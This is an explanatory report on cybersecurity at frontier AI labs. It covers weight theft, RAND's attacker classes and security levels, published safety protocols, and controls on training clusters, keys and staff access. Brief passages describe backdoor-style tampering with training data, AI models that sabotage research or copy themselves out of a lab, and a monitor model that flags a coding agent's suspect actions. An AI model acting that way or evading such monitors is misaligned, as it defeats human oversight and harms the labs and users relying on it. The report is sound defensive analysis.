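# Cybersecurity at frontier AI labs and the case for publishing safety and security protocols

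## What labs need to protect and what their protocols contain

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models among the most capable of their time. Besides the usual secrets of a technology company, they need to protect their model weights, the files that training produces. Anyone who copies these files and has enough computers can run the model. Since 2023 many labs have also published documents that describe how they test their models for severe dangers and what safeguards and security they apply. These documents have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but all can be called "safety and security protocols". Companies, researchers and lawmakers disagree about how much of these protocols outsiders should be able to read, especially the parts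 about security.

### Weights, and what a copy is worth

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them, called the architecture. The weights are random at the start of training. The lab's computers feed the model a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made the prediction better. After an enormous amount of text, the weights hold what the model has learned.

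Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is simpler and doesn't require the lab's help or permission. A computer loads the weights, splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and does the arithmetic the architecture specifies to produce the next token. It repeats this process until the answer is complete.

A thief's copy therefore works as well as the original but lacks most of its safeguards. The filters that block dangerous requests, the usage logs and the staff who close abusive accounts all stay with the lab. The copy is still trained to refuse such requests, but further training can remove those refusals at little cost. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation whose study of weight security gave the field much of its vocabulary, identified only two other things a thief would need. These are computing power for inference and the model's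 architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

RAND's figures, though now dated, show that training a frontier model already cost far more than running one in 2024. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Gemini Ultra had cost Google nearly $200 million. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

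Training has since become much more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training run of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost about $490 million. It calculated this in two ways, from the rental price of the chips and from the chips' depreciation plus the cost of about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to track the record cost of a training run, and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. These estimates have wide margins of error and cover only some models, so the most expensive run of 2026 may well have cost more.

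The cost of a single training run also understates what a thief saves, because labs spend most of their research computing on finding out what to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the computing used to serve customers, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models.

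Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Falling costs can make a model more attractive to steal, but part of the decline can come from newer, more efficient models, which doesn't help a thief who holds an old file. The trend also means that whatever a stolen model can do will soon be cheap for everyone, so the thief's lead over other people shrinks. Still, a state or a criminal group that wants a dangerous capability this year may not need that lead to last.

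The lab also cannot undo the loss. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked permanently, and cited reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### What else an attacker may want

Weights are one target among four, and a defence that works for them can be useless for the others.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make training or models better. They are compact enough that an engineer can leave with the outline of an architecture memorized, and RAND pointed out that many people need to know such details to do their jobs. The spending figures above show why these insights are valuable. If most of a lab's research computing goes to exploration, a rival who learns what worked can skip much of it and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, as Epoch AI observed.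 Stolen insights also help a thief build the next model, while stolen weights provide only the model as it was when it was taken.

An attacker may also want to control training. Someone who can alter the training data or code could train the model to behave normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure software or favour the attacker's interests. The lab would then distribute the tampered model to its customers. Labs can help protect against this by controlling who can change the data and code, and by keeping records that reveal changes afterwards. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to steal any data.

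A model's outputs are the easiest target to reach because the lab sells them. A developer can copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. An ordinary customer account may be enough. Quartz reported accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek and others had used distillation without authorisation, but added that the accusers had yet to release evidence of how much of China's recent progress came from it. Labs defend against distillation by watching for suspicious patterns of use, a largely separate task from securing files.

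RAND studied only the weights, partly because so much investment goes into them and partly because they are easier to defend. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing an unauthorised copy being transferred. Few people or programs need unrestricted access to the whole file. Most need only the model's answers, which a lab can provide through an interface that resists copying. But customers expect the model to be available at all hours, so the lab cannot protect the weights by keeping them offline.

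Some companies release their weights for anyone to download, after which there is no point in guarding any particular copy against theft. The important decision is the earlier one about whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. Until the company makes that decision, it has the same reasons as any other lab to keep the weights secure.

### Inside a protocol

A protocol starts from threat models, which are plausible accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was the first to propose such protocols. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published ones and finds that the most common threats are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each threat, a lab sets one or more capability thresholds,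 which are levels of ability at which it promises stronger protection. The lab runs tests, called evaluations, to establish whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the lab must provide deployment safeguards to stop users from drawing on the dangerous ability, and security measures to stop anyone from stealing the model. Governance provisions set out who makes these decisions, who checks them, and how the lab may amend the protocol.

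The following extract is invented, and no lab has published it, but it shows how the parts connect.

> **Invented extract: biological threats**
>
> *Threat.* A small group without expert training uses our model to produce a known pathogen.
>
> *Threshold B.* In a supervised trial on harmless stand-in tasks, novices who use the model succeed at least half as often as specialists.
>
> *Evaluation.* We run the trial before each release, and again each time we increase training compute fourfold.
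>
> *Response.* If a model reaches Threshold B, we release it only with filters that block requests for help producing pathogens, and we protect its weights against well-resourced criminal groups. Until that protection is in place, we pause further training.
>
> *Governance.* The head of safety decides whether the model has reached the threshold and reports to the board within fourteen days.

A protocol is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the lab will apply security Y. Its value depends on how clearly the lab has defined X. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide for labs and for readers of their policies, recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The invented threshold comes close to that standard because it contains a number, but most real ones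 are looser. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats. METR singled out xAI and Magic, a small coding company, for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its own protocol by arguing that the science is young and needs flexibility. This argument has some merit, since *Emerging Processes* also acknowledged that tests fixed in advance were unlikely to detect every risk reliably.

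Filters on a public service don't help if an attacker steals the model before its release. OpenAI's protocol therefore calls for security controls on "High" models during development. For models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release them. The UK government's guide warned that merely building a high-risk system can lead to harm if someone steals or leaks it.

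Actual protocols do not all contain every part. Of the twelve that METR compared, all describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven include security for the weights (the exception is from Naver, a South Korean internet company). Nine set capability thresholds. Nine also give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development, which is a more demanding promise. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. That gap is serious because weak testing can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed.

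The invented extract specifies the kind of attacker that the lab's security must withstand, but omits how the lab means to do it, including which machines hold the weights, who has access, and what triggers an alarm. A lab can publish a security target without publishing the arrangements for meeting it. Readers then know what the lab has promised but cannot tell whether it has kept the promise.

### How publication began

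Labs published the first protocols voluntarily. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The British government asked frontier labs to publish their safety policies before the international AI safety summit it was hosting on 1 and 2 November. Its October guide set out nine processes that such policies might cover, from model evaluations to the security of weights. Six of them matched commitments that many leading companies had made in July. The government stressed that all nine were optional. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

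At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols, and four more have joined them since. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the protocols, lists six of the remaining eight as not having published one, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

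Companies can revise their protocols after publishing them, since they write the rules themselves. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them dated February 2026 or later. Laws now require some developers to publish protocols, but the companies still write most of the content.

### The dispute

RAND wrote that labs hold a good deal of security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. But it also wrote that if a theft could harm people far beyond the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the risks affects everyone. Policymakers and others therefore need some shared understanding of how a lab's measures translate into actual security. The UK government's guide suggested that labs might share different information with governments, other labs, independent experts and the public. This suggestion is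 sensible, but it leaves open who belongs in each group and what each group gets to see.

People who want the law to require publication argue that outsiders can compare and criticise only what they can read. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' protocols on 65 criteria each, which would have been impossible if the companies had kept the documents private. Those who favour confidentiality reply that attackers can read the protocols too, and that describing a lab's defences helps anyone planning to get past them.

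Others doubt that publishing protocols is enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller protocols as legal deadlines approached. But it judged that the protocols had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. On this view, a lab can publish its full protocol and still be easy to steal from, so labs need a binding standard with on-site inspections.

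## RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

A lab can be safe from amateur hackers and still be open to a foreign intelligence service, so a claim that its weights are secure means little until someone specifies the attacker. Most people who argue about lab security specify the attacker using a scale from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes, estimates which methods of theft each class could carry out, and defines five matching levels of security. Two publications from 2026 extend this work. One applies the scale to research ideas, and the other is a draft standard for the top level.

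### How RAND built the scale

The main source was interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations. The rest were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half had therefore worked for the kind of company the scale is used to assess. These people know the systems best, but they also have a stake in which security measures others consider necessary.

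Nevo and colleagues compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, from the interviews and published sources. They range from tricking an employee into giving up a password to bribery, compromised suppliers and a military takeover. A method qualified if the researchers found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. Outsiders cannot check those cases, which concern a few advanced methods that some states use.

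The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They gave initial estimates, commented on drafts and discussed the results at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or verbal opinions instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not true averages. RAND disregarded any opinion that existing evidence directly contradicted.

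### Five classes of attacker

The classes are called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each definition gives a rough upper limit on an operation's staff, time and budget, and on what the attackers start with.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
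| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the lab |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
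| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class describes a type of operation, so the same government can appear in two of them. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are OC5. A lab's exposure therefore depends partly on how much a government wants its model.

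OC3 is the least uniform class. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Two attacks on the feasibility table

Feasibility scores run from 1 to 5, and each covers a 20-point band of probability. A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, carried out by the most capable kind of attacker in the class. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps.

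One of the 38 methods is to find and exploit an individual zero-day, a software flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. It scores 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3, and 5 for both OC4 and OC5. The biggest jump is from the lone professional (OC2) to the syndicate (OC3), and money probably explains part of it. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, depending on the platform. An OC2 attacker's whole budget would buy one of the cheapest, while an OC3 group could afford several.

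Another method is candidate placement, in which the attacker gets its own agent hired by the lab. This scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. Few criminal groups can supply someone who would pass a frontier lab's interviews and then work there for months, whereas intelligence services recruit and train people for such work.

To help decide where each defence enters the scale, RAND first assigned it to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. By that rule, a lab should start to defend against zero-days at SL2 and against planted employees at SL4. Nevo and colleagues then adjusted the lists in discussion with the experts, so the final levels don't follow the rule exactly. At SL3, rather than SL2, they tell labs to assume that attackers may have zero-days and to build two independent layers of defence, so that one unknown flaw is not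 enough to get through. SL3 also includes a programme against insider threats. Planted employees alone would not require one that early, but OC3 already includes disgruntled staff and scores 4 for both bribery and extortion.

The full table shows how much the threat grows with the attacker's capability. Ten of the 38 methods score above 1 for OC1, while all of them do for OC5, with 20 in the top band. Nine methods score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one class of state operation, although RAND's text counts eight. They include candidate placement, armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. A lab that prepares only for criminals could be vulnerable to all nine.

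Even a score of 1 is only limited reassurance, because it applies to a single attempt. If ten groups independently try an attack that has a 10 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

### Five levels of security

A system's security level is the number of the strongest class of attacker it can withstand. An SL1 system can likely thwart OC1 attackers, an SL2 system most OC2 attackers, and so on. The wording is weakest for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. RAND doesn't attach a probability to "likely" or "plausibly".

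Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND estimates are the minimum needed to meet that level's goal. Each list includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker to withstand | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, commercial security products, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of every copy; encrypted transfers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
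| SL3 | OC3 | Fewer people with access, who can use the weights only through a restricted interface; an insider-threat programme; tests by an elite outside team; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, occasional integrity tests of staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, protection equivalent to that of US top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

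SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The higher levels require much more of a lab. At SL4, a lab has to sacrifice productivity and convenience so that its staff can check every remaining route to the weights, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres.

Strength in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. A lab could have every SL4 control on its main storage and still lose its weights because a researcher left a second copy on an ordinary server. RAND lists extra copies with weaker protection among its 38 attack methods and gives them a score of 5 for both classes of state operation.

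In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". They believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Under the SL5 benchmark, weights therefore stay on an isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND thought that serving users at this level would need further research and specialised hardware. It suggested that the critical measures against the strongest attackers might take five years to develop and deploy, and that putting every SL5 measure in place would probably require help from national security agencies.

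### Limits of the scale

The scale is based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed least about the strongest attackers. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only about details of SL3. RAND's top two levels, SL4 and SL5, are a compromise between some experts' view that the SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop every attacker and others' view that no system could ever present a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

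The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some argued that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system, very useful and only slightly disruptive to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and seriously disruptive. The experts agreed more easily on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which contributed most to security, so a lab that has adopted nine tenths of a list may still lack the measures that matter most.

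They agreed more on priorities. Many independently stressed the need for modern, well-run basic security infrastructure. They also favoured confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. They shared a concern about insiders as well.

The scores may be too low for a real lab, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so an attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to develop may cost them little. The analysis also assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, and a lab whose own government might use its powers against it has a harder task. But the scores could also be too high, because the assumed target has only SL1 security and the same attacks should succeed less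 often against a lab with better defences. The table doesn't estimate how much less often, and its scores aren't the probability that a particular lab will lose its weights.

Another problem is that the scores describe feasibility in 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the methods as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five that are specific to AI systems. They didn't mark the search for zero-days, which AI could also make much cheaper. The definitions of the attacker classes partly account for this change, since they cover any operation "comparable to" a team of a given size. If AI lets one skilled person do the work of ten, that person's operation belongs in OC3 even if it costs $10,000. The benchmarks don't adjust this way, so a list of measures that could stop most syndicates in 2024 may no longer do so once many more attackers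 have a syndicate's abilities.

No one issues official SL certificates. RAND wrote that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that security teams should use them to inform their own decisions. Some of the benchmarks do refer to formal standards. SL3 includes the US government's requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' systems, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. An auditor could check whether a lab meets these standards, but passing would not establish that the lab can withstand the attackers each level is meant to stop.

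People often describe a lab as "roughly SL3". They may mean that the lab would probably stop a criminal syndicate, that it has adopted most of the SL3 measures, or only that its own security team rates it that way. The claim may also apply to just part of the lab. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. A lab could be at SL3 in one setting and SL2 in another. A useful claim would include the setting, whether the level refers to the attacker or the list of measures, and who made the assessment.

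### Extending the scale to research ideas

The 2024 levels deal with protecting files, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted them to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models. They consulted 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The group was strong in security engineering, hardware and espionage, but it included only one AI researcher, so its views are weak evidence of how much secrecy is possible before AI research suffers.

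Their list has 44 attack vectors, including 38 from the earlier framework, some of them substantially changed. Most of the six new ones work because people can see or overhear an idea. An attacker might draw information out of an employee in conversation, for example, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. Workshop participants observed that even the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

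The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A lab can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Saying only that a lab has reached "level 4" is therefore ambiguous, because the level could apply to either.

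The organising principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, the lab informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with access lists, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on protected insights takes place at approved sites, with travel restrictions and on-site living quarters for staff.

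Such rules would interfere with research, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. The experts in the study mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the burden in particular organisations. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most experts from intelligence work thought essential against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, that ISL3 is comparable to what defence contractors already do, and that labs seeking ISL4 or ISL5 would probably need partnerships with national security agencies.

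### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun to turn RAND's outline of SL5 into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (draft version 0.1, March 2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose 100-person technical track includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre providers. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This fits RAND's five-year estimate, but it may be too late. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that on the current path AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

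The SL5 draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue states each control in general terms and leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in. The draft keeps this text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, one existing control requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test their defences against it. The draft adds that systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights must have a physical limit on how fast data can leave, low enough that copying out a model would take impractically long.

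It covers only the requirements that a lab has to plan years ahead, which fall mainly into three areas:

- **Buildings.** Sensitive work takes place in rooms built to a subset of the US rules for facilities that handle secret intelligence, with shielding against electronic eavesdropping.
- **Hardware.** AI chips must be able to keep their memory closed to the computer that hosts them, even if an attacker controls that computer. Chip companies have to include such features before manufacturing begins, so labs must ask for them during the design phase.
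- **Staff.** Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, with stricter background checks and monitoring at the higher ones. Only people cleared to the top level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

The draft defines SL5 more broadly than RAND did. RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, while the draft also aims to protect research software and prevent sabotage. A lab could therefore meet RAND's definition of SL5 without meeting the draft's. The draft also counts AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

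Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. The staff's involvement suggests that the companies take the goal seriously. It doesn't independently confirm RAND's views, since at least three of the people thanked in the draft also advised RAND in 2024.

Several of the draft's open questions concern what a private company can do alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can match government clearances, and suggest that labs may need classified contracts or new laws to vet their staff adequately. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against a state. If not, labs would have to make large transfers of weights between sites on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training a model across several data centres. Under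 the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a facility complies. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

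## How weights and training systems are protected

A training cluster produces a frontier model's weights, a storage system keeps the finished file, and servers load copies of it to answer customers. The weights cannot be kept offline like a cryptocurrency "cold wallet" (an example in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, 2024), so a lab has to defend them while they are in use.

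Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, sorts the routes to stealing model weights by three stages of an attack. Attackers can first enter the lab's systems through an employee's laptop, a supplier, an office or a cloud service. They then widen their access until it includes the weights, and finally move the data past the lab's monitoring. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to block these routes. Most follow the practice of other security-conscious companies, and each gives the lab another chance to stop an attacker who has got past the others.

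### Isolating the training cluster

A training cluster consists of thousands of AI chips that hold the unfinished weights in memory and constantly exchange updates. The cluster also regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. An attacker who controls a machine in the cluster may therefore gain access to a model that the lab hasn't finished testing.

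The main defence is to restrict what the cluster can connect to. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a "deny-by-default" rule for traffic leaving the company's research systems, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud in June 2024. Machines could contact only internet addresses on an approved list, and private links to storage and other services kept the list short. A malicious program inside the cluster would have had no direct way to send data to its author. Some riskier jobs ran inside gVisor, software that adds a barrier between a program and the machine's operating system. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI later began keeping internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval for internet access.

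Isolation slows research because researchers are always trying new software and datasets, and each new connection needs approval. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions were sometimes vital, but that other controls had to compensate for them. An attacker can also use an exception, or take over a site on the approved list.

Protecting training systems disrupts research more now that models write and run their own code during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing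 for release. Model-written code now has to run in a sandbox, a closed environment with few permissions. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that compromising a single program or service would not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI reported that security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and in August 2026 a significant number of jobs for its new Astra models were still on hold. Its new monitoring also used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. These figures are unusually concrete, but they apply to models that OpenAI thought might be exceptionally good at hacking, so isolating an ordinary cluster should be less burdensome.

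### Keeping data and code intact

Labs also need to stop saboteurs from changing training code or data unnoticed.

Review is the basic control for code. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and engineers must sign each change with a cryptographic key that proves who made it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, describes two additional automatic checks. A Claude model checks proposed changes for security flaws and for differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Other tests confirm that basic security rules still hold, for example that two machines that shouldn't exchange traffic can't.

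RAND also recommends a "gold image", a protected master copy of all the software that guards the weights. The lab would frequently compare the software in use with this copy, and any difference would point to a mistake or a break-in. RAND proposed this to prevent theft, but noted that labs could extend it to protect the rest of the system from tampering.

Review takes engineers' time and delays changes, so Anthropic uses Claude to review routine ones, partly to limit the delay. The main gap is research code, which Anthropic's staff merge into the main codebase less consistently, so fewer of these checks apply to it.

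Training data is harder to protect. A lab can compute a fingerprint of each approved dataset, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, and check it again before training. This reveals later tampering but doesn't help if the data was already bad when it arrived. Much of the data comes from the public internet or commercial suppliers, which the lab has little control over. Anthropic guards against poisoned data and other sabotage of training but wrote that it "cannot rule them out definitively". In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, warned that covert sabotage might make a model worse only gradually and could set a lab far behind before anyone noticed.

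Attackers can also get in through outside software. RAND cites a December 2022 incident in which attackers compromised a component of PyTorch, a widely used program for training models. Anthropic scans the outside components it uses, verifies software packages, and buys hardware only from vetted vendors. RAND says labs should hold any supplier with access to sensitive material to the same security standard as the lab itself. For models that need the strongest protection, it recommends using only software that the lab wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

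That would be a severe restriction in a field that relies on shared code. Labs following RAND's third level would also have little time to check whether a critical security update is itself safe, because they would have to install it within two days on staff devices and seven days on production systems.

AI agents add a newer problem because they write much of the code that people are supposed to review. By early 2026, Anthropic used a second model to check at least 10 percent of its coding agent's code edits and commands, for more than 90 percent of employees. In small tests, mostly on artificial examples, this model caught 91 to 100 percent of planted attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, other software summarised the remaining flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic hadn't tested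 the filter, so the detection rates don't show how often a real attack would reach a person.

### Storing few copies and guarding the keys

RAND recommends keeping a trained model's weights only on servers, in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and customer service. Researchers should not be able to make their own copies, and each authorised copy should need approval from several people, including a senior executive. These limits address the risk of a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. Anthropic enforces a similar rule with cloud settings that block anyone from saving weights outside its protected storage.

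These restrictions are inconvenient for researchers, who have to run even quick experiments on shared systems under the lab's rules. Not every lab had accepted that inconvenience by May 2025, when Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

Labs also encrypt the stored file, so that someone who steals a disk, breaks into a storage account or intercepts an encrypted copy on the network gets only scrambled data. Encryption doesn't help against an attacker who can get the file decrypted, so the lab has to guard the keys at least as carefully as the weights. RAND recommends keeping the keys on dedicated machines that don't also run less secure software and aren't shared with other organisations.

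A key management service does this job. It holds the keys, ideally in tamper-resistant hardware, and carries out a few operations with them for users and programs that have permission. A good one never reveals its master keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with a company that specialises in AI security, points out that a thief then needs permission to use the key instead of the key itself. It compares three places to run the service:

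| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Easiest to use, and may already be able to check which program is asking for a key | An attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account can grant themselves permission |
| A machine the lab controls | Taking over the lab's cloud account is no longer enough | The lab has to build the service securely and protect its connection to the servers |
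| Inside the protected hardware that runs the model | The key never leaves that hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some of this hardware has no permanent storage |

RAND's top two levels effectively require the third option. At the highest level, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering a key, so a lab that lost the key could lose the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a less demanding precaution for especially risky models, which is to keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

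### Letting staff use a model without copying it

RAND describes three ways to let researchers train, test and study a model without giving them a chance to copy the whole file.

One way to protect weights is to let researchers use them only through a few approved functions. A researcher can send in text and get an answer, or send in the corrections needed for further training, while the weights stay on the server. The security team has to examine every function, because some are less safe than they look. For example, a tool that shows one weight at a time lets anyone who can run it often enough read out all of them.

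The lab can also let researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, while limiting how much data comes out. RAND's example is a monthly quota of one gigabyte per person. For work that doesn't fit either arrangement, researchers can use a sealed room with no network connection, where they have full access to the weights but cannot bring electronic devices in or out. This is the most flexible option but the hardest to provide for many people.

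All three interfere with existing work. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) are designed to work with full access to the weights. Safety researchers are among the heaviest users of these tools, so a lab that restricts access to its weights without building replacement tools makes some of its safety work harder.

RAND's third level also limits how many people can use each route. At most 100 people may run their own code with limited output, 50 may enter the isolated environment, and 20 may make copies. These limits reduce the number of people an attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate, but the lab still has to trust the people who have access.

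#### Approval by two people

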